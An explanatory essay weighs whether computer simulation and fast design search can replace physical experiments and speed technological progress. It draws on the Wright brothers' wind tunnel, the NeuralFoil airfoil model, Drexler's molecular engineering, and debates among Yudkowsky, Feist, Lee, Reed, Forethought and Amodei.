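# Simulation-based search and the pace of technological progress

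## What simulation-based search is and what the question asks

In simulation-based search, which some writers call offline search, a computer program generates candidate designs, scores each one in a model of how it would behave, and keeps the best before anyone builds anything. The older method is physical testing, which means trying out a real object or organism, as in a prototype test, a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial. Evolution had only physical tests, and engineers had little else for most of history. Physical tests are usually slow, while a computer can score thousands of candidates a second in some fields. People disagree about whether this speed difference lets technology as a whole advance much faster, and they often mean different things by the question.

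### One wing, two methods

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright's glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated. According to NASA, their calculation relied on tables by the German experimenter Otto Lilienthal and on a standard constant, the Smeaton coefficient. The brothers came to doubt both, so they built a wind tunnel, a long wooden box with a fan at one end. By NASA's account, they needed nearly a month to get the air to flow evenly through it. They cut, hammered, filed and soldered strips of steel into between one and two hundred small wings, ran quick tests in October, and picked the most promising for closer study. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models in the formal tests, which began on November 22 and had produced the main results by mid-December. The brothers measured each wing at 45 angles, which made about 1,700 combinations of shape and angle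 in a little over three weeks. The glider they designed from the data flew much better in 1902.

*NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) describes a program that does a comparable job for airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The user describes a shape with 18 numbers, and the program returns its lift, drag and other properties. On a laptop it evaluates 100,000 cases in 1 to 12 seconds, depending on how much accuracy the user wants. XFoil, the established program that calculates the airflow from physics, takes 42 minutes. At those rates, XFoil would need less than a minute to evaluate as many cases as the Wrights' 1,700 measurements, and the most accurate version of NeuralFoil would need about a fifth of a second. This comparison somewhat understates the Wrights' work, because they also tested different wing outlines and wings stacked in pairs and threes, which a program for single cross-sections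 does not cover.

Sharpe and Hansman also tried their program on a problem with a known answer, the central airfoil of *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft built at MIT. The program had to minimize average drag over six values of lift while leaving room inside the wing for its spars and keeping the rear edge thick enough to manufacture. In about seven seconds, it produced an airfoil that closely resembled the one the engineer Mark Drela had designed for the real aircraft. It also performed about as well, although the performance figures came from XFoil and not from wind-tunnel or flight tests. The computed airfoil had a slight hollow on its underside, where Drela's was flatter. The aircraft's skin was a thin plastic film, which would have lifted off the ribs over the hollow and formed a bubble. The program did not account for this because the skin was not part of the problem it was given.

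### The loop

The tunnel and the program run the same loop: propose a candidate, score it, keep or discard it, and repeat, usually with new candidates that resemble the ones that did well. K. Eric Drexler made this loop central to *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book on molecular machinery, and argued that evolution and engineering share it. His simplest case is a test-tube experiment by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman. A viral protein helps RNA molecules copy themselves, with occasional errors, and the variants that copy fastest crowd out the rest. Roughly the same molecule of 220 subunits comes to dominate, whatever sequence the experimenter starts with. Thomas Edison followed the loop in his workshop when he carbonized paper, bamboo and spider webs in search of a lamp filament. An engineer follows it on paper by calculating how far a beam will bend, making the beam thicker in the design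 and calculating again.

How far the likeness extends is disputed. *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey, 2008) examines three theories that explain technology in Darwinian terms and asks whether they are truly evolutionary. Whatever the answer, speed depends on where the proposals and the scores come from, and the processes differ a good deal in both. Mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs. Edison had at least some knowledge of materials. NeuralFoil can calculate how drag responds to a small change in each of the 18 numbers, so an optimizer can move directly towards a better shape. An organism gets its score by living or dying. Drexler heads one of his chapters with Karl Popper's remark that criticism makes our theories "suffer in our stead", and in much the same way a simulated design can fail in place of a real one.

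Software and robots can automate the loop without simulating anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes "self-driving laboratories", in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out on real material, and the result determines the next choice. Eve, an early system of this kind, screened compounds for use as drugs. Such a laboratory removes the delays of human labor and scheduling, but each experiment still takes as long as its chemistry requires.

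### Terms

The design space is the set of all designs that a search could consider. For NeuralFoil, it is every shape that the 18 numbers can describe. If each number could take just ten values, there would be a billion billion shapes, and scoring them all with the most accurate version would take nearly four million years. Even a very fast search can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the space, so its results depend heavily on how well it chooses which designs to try.

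A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a candidate would behave, and throughput is the number of candidates that can be scored in a given time. When a simulator is too slow, engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator or of experimental results. NeuralFoil is a surrogate for XFoil, and its training data came from nearly eight million randomly generated cases that took a computing cluster about a day to run. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, point out that a surrogate is worth having only if it saves more effort than its training takes. They also note that "surrogate" is a relative term, since an ordinary simulation can itself be an easier substitute for a real experiment. Both the simulator and the surrogate can introduce errors. On a demanding set of test cases, NeuralFoil's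 drag figures differ from XFoil's by 2% on average, and that number does not include XFoil's own errors in predicting real airflow.

Validity, written ρ, is the correlation between a candidate's score in the simulator and its performance in reality. A value of 1 means that the score tracks performance perfectly, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. A simulator can be inaccurate and still have high validity, as the Wrights' trouble with the Smeaton coefficient shows. The accepted value was 0.005, but the brothers estimated about 0.0033 from their own flights. Because calculated lift is proportional to the coefficient, the accepted value overstated every wing's lift by about half but didn't change how the wings ranked. A designer who used it could still pick the best wing from a set, but would then build it too small to carry the load.

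The opposite failure is harder to notice. Feldkamp and colleagues give the example of a forest-fire simulation that predicts the right number of burned trees but has the fire spreading in the wrong direction. It matches the recorded totals but is useless for deciding where to send firefighters.

Searching harder makes this second kind of error more dangerous. An optimizer keeps whatever scores highest, and some candidates score high only because the model is wrong about them. Overoptimization means searching a flawed simulator so hard that the winning designs win because of its errors. Sharpe and Hansman checked for it by rescoring their *Daedalus* airfoil in XFoil, and found little sign of it. That check can catch errors NeuralFoil added, but not errors it inherited from XFoil. The sim-to-real gap is the performance a design loses when it moves from the simulator to the real world.

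### Three kinds of evaluator

Some simulators, such as XFoil, start from physical laws. Finite element analysis does too. It divides a complicated shape such as a car frame into simple pieces and applies the laws of elasticity to each. In principle these methods can handle a design unlike anything yet built, provided that the program's laws cover everything that matters and the calculation doesn't take too much computing power. They also contain some fitting. For example, XFoil uses fitted curves to describe the thin layer of air next to the wing.

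Other models learn from data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and its developers have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. These models are fast, and most reliable on cases close to the examples they learned from. NeuralFoil therefore reports a confidence value, which falls towards zero as a shape moves away from its training data. It also has some physics built in, so turning the airfoil and its angle upside down exactly reverses the predicted lift. Many working simulators also combine learning from data with built-in physics.

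Other evaluators are exact, meaning that nothing outside the computer could contradict them. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and a proof checker determines whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. King makes the same distinction when he observes that mathematics establishes its claims by proof, while empirical science needs physical experiments.

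An early success of simulation-based search came in 1981, when Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered a tournament of *Traveller TCS*, a naval war game with about two hundred pages of rules, using a fleet developed with his program EURISKO. According to Drexler, the program designed fleets and simulated battles between them each night, and Lenat culled the results each morning. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the outcome. The fleet won every round, although nobody on the project had ever played the game, and a very different fleet won again in 1982 after the organizers had changed the rules. Lenat still had to guess what his opponents would bring, but the simulator could reproduce combat exactly because the game's rules defined it completely. For the same reason, results from games and mathematics are good evidence of what search can do with a perfect score, but weak evidence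 of what it can do for drugs or alloys, where the score may be wrong.

### Four quantities and three claims

How much simulation-based search speeds up a project depends on how many candidates are tried, how long each trial takes, how well the score predicts reality, and how much of the project consists of such trials. The airfoil example shows an enormous gain in the first two. It shows less about the third, because nearly all of NeuralFoil's accuracy figures compare it with XFoil. Sharpe and Hansman do include one comparison with wind-tunnel data, in which NeuralFoil predicted lift and drag fairly well and the twisting force less well. The example doesn't show how much of a project consists of such trials.

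*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates that last quantity with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour in the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, making it two and a half times as fast. The hour in the store is then the bottleneck, so an even faster car hardly helps.

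People often confuse the claim that simulation speeds up design with the larger claim that it speeds up whole technologies. The first is plainly true for airfoils. But an aircraft also needs engines, materials, a factory and flight tests, and faster airfoil design speeds up none of these. In his lecture notes, Raj (2020) recalls a conversation at a party in February 1991 about the YF-22, a prototype fighter. Someone asked how many more design cycles the project could fit in thanks to better airflow simulation, and the answer was zero. One remark at a party is thin evidence, but Raj, who worked on such simulations, called it a jolt of reality.

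The most ambitious claim, that simulation could make most physical experiments unnecessary, does not follow from the other two. A simulator that rules out nine bad candidates out of ten saves a great deal of laboratory time, but the tenth must still be tested. Technological progress could also speed up without simulation, for example through faster laboratory robots. And even if experiments became unnecessary, building a factory might still take years.

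The main positions differ mostly over the second and third claims. Drexler and If Anyone Builds It hold that enough thought and calculation can replace most experiments, though both accept that some waiting for results would remain. The opposing view is that experiments set the pace, because no simulator yet captures enough of reality. A third position is that the answer varies by field, depending on how good the available simulators are and how long a physical test takes.

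## The case that thought and simulation can replace most experiments

Supporters of this view argue that a good enough designer with plenty of computing power could work mostly from measurements people have already made, and would need few new experiments.

### Designing ahead

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished predicting scientific discoveries from predicting technology. Nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who knew it would already have made it. Predicting future technology is "merely difficult", since engineers can work from established scientific laws. They can therefore develop hardware "in the world of mind and computation" before they cut any metal. Drexler used the term "design ahead" for designing things before the tools to build them exist. His main example was the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build objects by putting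 reactive molecules in place. Engineers could design and simulate products for assemblers years before anyone had one, then start building from a stock of finished designs as soon as the first assembler worked.

Drexler expected automated engineering to take over much of this work. By this he meant software that turns a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. To estimate its speed, he compared brains with electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental switches in the 1980s were a hundred million times faster. Electronic signals also travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Drexler used the smaller factor and concluded that a brainlike electronic device could think about a million times faster than a person. At that rate, a year of engineering thought would take about half a minute. The estimate is based only on hardware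 speeds, so it doesn't address whether anyone could write the software.

Drexler accepted that machine engineers would still need experiments, but some of these could be quick too. He estimated that an assembler's arm would be fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. That would speed up tests on molecular parts, but not a trial of a drug that takes six weeks to work.

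Drexler later called this way of working exploratory engineering. Nanotechnology Now describes it as a bridge between science and engineering, in which someone applies the best available science to a practical problem carefully enough that cautious engineers may be willing to try the result. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's favorite precedent, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who used known physics to show that rockets could leave the Earth. Tsiolkovsky was right, but he published his main result in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957, after many test firings.

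Hanson makes the same objection to Drexler's own designs. He agrees that physics allows the molecular factories Drexler describes, but points out that this is little evidence of when they will arrive. In 2013 he guessed that the field had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years, which left one to three centuries to go. He extrapolated from the work of human engineers, so his guess doesn't establish what automated ones could do.

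Drexler (2006) reported in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that computing power had grown 10,000-fold in twenty years, which allowed larger and more accurate molecular models. Chemists had designed and made simple molecular machines, but advanced ones existed only as designs and simulations. Drexler had also dropped the tiny self-replicating assemblers that were central to his first proposal, because further study had convinced him that they were needlessly complex. He now proposed desktop factories, which he calculated could produce their own weight in products within hours. He made this correction without building anything, as a defender of design ahead would hope. But a committee of the U.S. National Research Council that reviewed the calculations in 2006 concluded that quantities such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and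 it asked for experimental demonstrations.

Sympathizers and critics of molecular nanotechnology agree more than one might expect. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, by the physicist Richard Jones, a critic, calls Drexler's technical book careful and finds no obvious breach of physical law in his proposals, though it also raises difficulties. *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends the reasoning behind molecular factories but concedes that nobody has calculated the behavior of a whole one atom by atom. He writes that the argument for them is abstract and qualitative, and that such reasoning sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories available.

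### Margins of safety

Engineers have ways of coping with incomplete knowledge, and Drexler made these central to his later book *Radical Abundance*, which the website Farnam Street quotes at length. If predictions are off by as much as 10% for reasons nobody understands, a scientist has a puzzle to solve, but an engineer can add a 50% margin of safety and move on. For example, if a bracket has to hold 100 kilograms, the engineer can design it to hold 150, and it will still hold 135 if its real strength is 10% lower than calculated.

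Drexler adds that engineers can choose what they need to predict. He lists the weather, crystal growth and the folding of membrane proteins as problems that researchers had only partly solved. (AlphaFold has since made great progress on protein folding.) These are all spontaneous processes that nobody designed to be predictable. An engineer, by contrast, can build a machine from well-understood parts, allow for variation, and divide it into modules so that a problem in one does not spread to the others. Engineers also benefit from having several possible answers. A car manufacturer can choose among three workable suspension designs, whereas at least two of three rival theories of an elephant's ancestry must be wrong.

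Drexler's claim is more plausible because he allows knowledge of the parts to come from "calculation or testing". An engineer who looks up the strength of a steel is relying on experiments that somebody else did, perhaps decades ago, and thousands of other designs can use the same figures. Each new design could therefore need very few physical tests, even though science as a whole still depends on them.

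A margin works only if the designer has some idea of how wrong the calculation could be. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced a third of its calculated lift, so with a 50% margin it would still have had only half the lift it needed. The extra also has to be harmless. Extra strength in a bridge wastes steel, but a drug dose that is 50% too high may poison the patient.

### Substitutes for experiments

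The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization behind *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the most systematic list of ways to avoid or shorten experiments. It argues that very fast thinkers would work hard to shorten any wait for results. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a one-day test would seem to last 27 years.

The simplest substitute for a new experiment is to think harder about existing observations. The site compares this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. The simulator encodes earlier observations as physical laws and measured properties such as weight and friction.

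Another approach is to find a faster test that is about as reliable, as the Wrights did when they moved from gliders to a wind tunnel. Researchers may also be able to build equipment that speeds up a whole series of experiments. One example on the site is a single bacterium, made to order, with the genes to make every drug a researcher wants to try, which would replace many separate orders to a laboratory. Another is a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. Both ideas are speculative, and either would take a lot of laboratory work to develop before it reduced the work needed for later experiments.

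Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace one slow, reliable test. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all 25 tests use the same kind of cell, and those cells lack whatever makes a drug toxic in people, all 25 will miss the toxicity.

The site also suggests combining several tests into one and using extra thought to untangle the results. Pooled blood testing is a simple example. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a virus. A laboratory numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten pools. The first pool gets a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative as 0 gives the number of the infected sample. The laboratory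 needs ten tests instead of 1,000 and can run them all at once. But if two samples are infected, a pool tests positive when either has a 1 in that digit, so the combined results may point to a healthy sample.

The last substitute is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. The site's example is GPS. A test satellite launched in 1977, NTS-2, had a correction for Einstein's theory of relativity that controllers could switch on. They left it off for about three weeks, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. This differs a little from the history given on the site, according to which the satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. The switch let the controllers launch before everyone agreed about relativity, but they still did the experiment, in orbit. Covering both possibilities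 was also unusually easy compared with, for example, designing a wing, which can have only one shape at a time.

The site contrasts software with space probes as practical evidence that thought can replace tests. Programmers experiment constantly because changes are easy to make. Spacecraft engineers cannot, so they put far more effort into getting the design right and give the probe general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth. They seem to replace some tests with thought, but they also shake, heat and freeze a probe before launching it.

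### Mercury and the eclipse

The site's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. During the solar eclipse of May 1919, expeditions organized by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the sun and found that the sun's gravity bent their light as the theory predicted. If Anyone Builds It argues that waiting for this result did not delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

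The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the shift from his new theory, general relativity, and got the right figure. The theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit Mercury, so the old measurement was almost as good a test as a new one would have been. It had already counted against a draft of the theory, from which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated a shift of only 18 arcseconds in 1913.

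Scientists often give less credit for explaining old data than for predicting new data. The site calls this a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. A better reason for it is that a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any existing record and still fail on the next case, and simulators often have many such parameters.

The site also says that the test took eight years, which is right only if the count starts in 1911. That year Einstein published a first estimate of how far the sun would bend starlight, which was half the correct value. He doubled it in 1915 using the finished theory, and the eclipse that tested it came three and a half years later. This correction strengthens the site's argument, because Einstein found his error by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. The site adds that a civilization with spaceflight could test the theory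 in less than a day with clocks on satellites, but this is less convincing because satellites didn't exist in 1915.

The example supports the claim that a new theory may need no new data, but not the claim that data are unnecessary. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had found the discrepancy in records of Mercury crossing the face of the sun, which went back to 1697. Without those records, Einstein could not have used Mercury to tell the finished theory from the draft. Le Verrier himself wrongly attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, because he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades. His reasoning was much the same in both cases, and astronomers needed a telescope to show that Neptune was there.

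### Expertise as simulation

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes a more general argument that old records can replace new experience, starting from research on human experts. In this account, experts have learned many patterns, which they use to judge what to expect and what to do. In unfamiliar situations, they use these patterns to run mental simulations. For example, a firefighter who needs to lift someone out of a difficult spot imagines attaching the harness in different places and considers which would put dangerous force on the body.

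Sotala argues that machines could improve on both abilities. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, possibly because working memory cannot hold more. Computer models can already have tens of thousands of variables. But combining different kinds of model as flexibly as people do would probably take much more computing power, and Sotala accepts that hardware could limit the gains.

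Sotala accepts that chaos limits prediction but doubts that people are close to those limits. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors grow with time, and each further day of accuracy may require vastly more measurements. As evidence that people can do better, he cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, and by the end of the second year the best had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Moderately better thinking may therefore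 let people predict much further ahead.

This is encouraging evidence about judgment, but design is a different task. A forecaster assigns a probability to a stated outcome and can revise it as news comes in, whereas a designer must find one good candidate among billions and so risks overoptimization.

Experts also need feedback to learn. Sotala cites research that found real expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters, but poor performance in fields where people seldom find out whether they were right, such as parole decisions. If an AI could get feedback only by acting in the world, it could learn only as fast as events unfolded. But Sotala argues that records can provide feedback too. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing serious ones. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to work out what they missed. An AI could similarly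 test its predictions about people against the huge online record of human behavior, and could study many cases at once.

Chess is a favorable case, since its rules allow a perfect simulation. Sotala acknowledges that a machine's simulation of people could only be as good as its current understanding of them, and that the machine would need outside data to discover its mistakes. Existing records can supply some of that data, but they cover only what somebody has already done, and may contain nothing on how an alloy nobody has made would crack.

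Sotala expects mathematics and software security to need little contact with the outside world, and mathematics has since progressed much as he expected. He thinks physics would probably need new experiments, although an AI might gain enough power from the easier fields alone. Drexler would answer that most engineering needs only the physics we already have.

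## The case that experiment sets the pace, and the view that it varies by field

Skeptics argue that designers of drugs, alloys and molecular machines need facts nobody has measured, and that the calculations that might replace those measurements are often too large to run. They rarely dispute that physicists know the laws governing these things.

### Known laws and missing measurements

Feist (2023), in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, made this argument about microscopic machines that copy themselves. The post replies to Yudkowsky, who thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could design such machines with few or no experiments. Feist accepts that a more intelligent designer would learn more from each observation, but points out that it can't learn from observations nobody has made. No one yet knows how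 the parts of a new kind of nanomachine would interact with each other and with their surroundings, so good laboratories would have to build prototypes and report in detail how the prototypes failed.

Some complicated machines do work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, send it to a factory and expect it to run. Feist argues that this is possible because chipmakers have already studied each chip and can state how it behaves in normal use. Drexler's advice to build from well-understood parts therefore works for circuit boards, but a designer of nanomachines would first have to make the parts and study them.

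Another objection is that a computer could simulate the experiments. The standard model of particle physics describes matter at small scales extremely well, and Feist agrees that it probably covers everything a nanomachine does. But exact calculations quickly become too large. An exact quantum description of 50 particles with only two states each takes about a quadrillion numbers, and every further particle doubles the count. Scientists therefore describe most complicated systems with approximate models, and they need experiments to check that the details they left out don't matter. *Contra EY* (2022), an earlier reply to Yudkowsky, distinguishes the assumption that a computer could simulate a physical system perfectly from the assumption that it could do so efficiently, and Feist's doubts are about the second.

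Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this style of reasoning would have failed badly in 2008. Proteins fold under many weak forces in close balance, and people told him at the time that even a superintelligence could not predict the result. He had claimed only that it could do so for special proteins chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, though it was far from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if a superintelligence could not solve a few cases chosen for being easy.

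AlphaFold weakens one half of Feist's argument and supports the other. It shows that a program can predict how a complicated molecule behaves without calculating everything from the laws of physics, so the size of that calculation need not be an obstacle. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a similar collection for nanomachines. Yudkowsky's point about picking easy cases is a better reply to Feist, because a designer who can choose the molecule may need much less data about molecules in general.

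Readers of the exchange added that AlphaFold 2 still made errors, and that errors compound. If a machine has 100 essential parts, each with an independent 95% chance of working as predicted, the whole machine works about once in 170 attempts. At 99% per part, it works only 37% of the time. Physical tests prevent this build-up because an engineer can find and fix a failed part before adding the next. The reader who raised the problem agreed that good predictions would reduce the number of experiments, but doubted that they could reduce it to zero.

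Another reader replied that a good designer would include backups and ways for the machine to correct itself. In the example with 95% reliability, giving every part an independent backup raises the chance of success from under 1% to 78%. But a backup designed from the same mistaken theory will probably fail for the same reason as the original.

One reader defended approximate simulation by pointing to density functional theory, a standard method in chemistry that tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every electron separately. It is fairly accurate and takes far less time than a full quantum calculation. Researchers can check a fast method like this against a slower one, or against published measurements such as the heating curve of water, which depends on the interactions of a huge number of molecules. They also need detailed simulation only for the basic parts. For example,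 chip designers simulate how charge moves through one transistor, then use a much simpler description of it when they simulate a circuit. This works very well for chips, although engineers fit those simple descriptions to measurements of real transistors.

### Trial and error in new fields

*Contra EY* also argues from history that engineering projects can go quickly when they build on decades of earlier work, but take much longer when inventors have little to build on. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter, the P-80, in 143 days, and Moderna produced a first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But by the post's count, 63 years passed between the first proof of concept for a submarine and one that could sink a warship, and 36 years between the first synthetic mRNA and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. The post concludes that a superintelligence would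 also need decades of trial and error to develop something truly new.

The contrast between new and established fields is convincing, but the dates don't show how much of the delay came from experiments. Inventors also waited for money, for other people's inventions and for others to take an interest. Some of the dates are doubtful too. The post dates the first mass-produced airplane to about 1926, but factories made tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War.

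In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that trial and error is hard to avoid. More computing power makes a chess program stronger because the rules are simple and both players can see the whole board, which lets the program look dozens of moves ahead. Lee thinks invention depends at least as much on knowledge, which computing power can't supply. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 would hardly help, because they mostly cover what she already knows, and to go further she has to discover something new. Edison tried 1,600 materials for his lamp filament, and startups sell a basic version of a product early because they can't work out in advance whether customers want it. In a later essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable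 superintelligence*, Lee applies the point to simulators, arguing that nobody can make them accurate without a great many observations of what they simulate.

Lee asked about this the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that sends out blueprints for molecular manufacturing. Bostrom replied that a structure might depend on some quantity that an ordinary designer would have to measure precisely. A smarter designer, he said, would see how large the design space is and choose another structure that works whatever the quantity turns out to be. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anybody measuring them. Drexler and Yudkowsky give much the same answer, and it is probably their side's best. But Lego bricks fit together reliably because the company measures and molds them very precisely in the factory. The designer also has to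 know roughly how large the uncertainty is, as with a margin of safety.

A reader of Lee's essay objected that chess and the real world are not so different, since physics is also a set of rules. Chess programs don't calculate every possibility either. Early ones relied on rules of thumb people had learned by playing, such as counting a rook as five points, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from scratch by playing against itself. This is a fair reply to the idea that machines can only use knowledge people give them, but AlphaZero's practice games were real chess. To practice making lamp filaments, a program would need a model of how carbonized bamboo burns out, and someone would have to test that model against real filaments.

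### Skills and markets

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the argument from physical measurements to practical skills. He thinks AI systems that had taken over AI research could not become expert at everything else without leaving the data center, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task step by step. Learning from this material is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed adds that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Programming is an exception, because the code people put online is the work itself.

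Reed's first objection to simulating the practice is that a system can't tell whether it is improving unless it can check its results against the real task. Even in programming, he writes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a test called SWE-Bench. A system that trained against the graders could keep raising its score without writing more useful code, which is overoptimization in a different setting. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

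Reed also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that buyers reveal what they value by choosing among real products. Until they choose, that information doesn't exist anywhere, so a simulator can't contain it, however powerful the computer. Reed compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game for which he spends weeks preparing a strategy that bears no relation to the game after about five minutes.

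The board game is a weak example. EURISKO's fleet won its war game after simulated battles, so Reed's experience may be better evidence about planning by hand than about simulation. His argument about markets is stronger, but it covers only some designs. It applies to a new phone, because sales depend on choices people haven't made yet. But whether an alloy cracks under a certain load doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so an engineer could measure that, or perhaps calculate it, before offering the alloy to customers.

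The research organization Forethought (2026) answers this kind of objection by separating a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games. A network design invented for text also works for images, sound and robot control. People's ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and physicists now use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects that AI researchers, human or artificial, could develop a better learning algorithm using only digital tasks. They could test it on very different tasks, such as using accounting software or playing a large online game, and improve it until it worked on all of them. It would then probably work on physical tasks too.

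With such an algorithm, a system would need no more examples than a person does. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. It acknowledges that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times more text than a person ever processes, and that it isn't clear how much more data-efficient training from scratch has become. It also expects some companies to refuse to share their data. Still, it guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of an explosion in AI research.

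This is a good answer to Reed on skills, although it depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet built. It does not show that simulation can replace experience of the world, because the new algorithm would still need the recordings, which cover only what people already do. A system could learn from four months of video how to run a clinical trial, but not whether a new drug will keep patients alive for five years. Even human researchers, who learn efficiently from few examples, have to wait for that result.

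### Limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this but still expects very fast progress. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a project may similarly gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

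Missing data is one of five limits on Amodei's list. Another is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate. A third is that some systems are chaotic. He thinks even a very powerful AI could predict these only slightly further ahead than people can, which makes him less hopeful than Sotala. Laws, institutions and habits also slow progress, and physics sets some absolute limits, such as the speed of light. Amodei expects that intelligence will in time make it possible to get around many of the other limits, for instance by developing cell experiments to replace slower animal experiments. How much intelligence helps would vary by task and field.

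He forecasts that "powerful AI" could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He reasons that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. This suggests to him that skill is scarce, and that a great many skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

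Amodei is very doubtful about 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments must be done in sequence. If a discovery takes ten animal experiments of three months each, and researchers need each result to design the next, it will take two and a half years however many laboratories work on it. Separate discoveries can be pursued in parallel, so he is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

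Amodei's main example of a late discovery is less clear than he suggests. CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes, began as part of the immune system of bacteria, and he says it took 25 years for anyone to see that it could be put to this use. Researchers noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but the experiment showing that they protect bacteria against viruses came only in 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, the inventors lacked a fact they needed. More talented scientists might have run the experiment sooner, but they would still have had to run it. The history of mRNA vaccines is just as ambiguous. *Contra EY* attributes their 36 years of development to trial and error, while Amodei cites the vaccines as a promising idea that other scientists failed to support.

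Amodei's forecast could also be right even if simulators of cells and bodies remain poor, because he describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs real experiments, either through robots or by telling people what to do. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* reads the forecast this way and concludes that biologists would need much faster experiments and better datasets to achieve it.

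Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress than Amodei does, because legal and institutional constraints and human failings are harder to overcome than he thinks. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds him too cautious and asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks he describes.

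### The forecast in 2026

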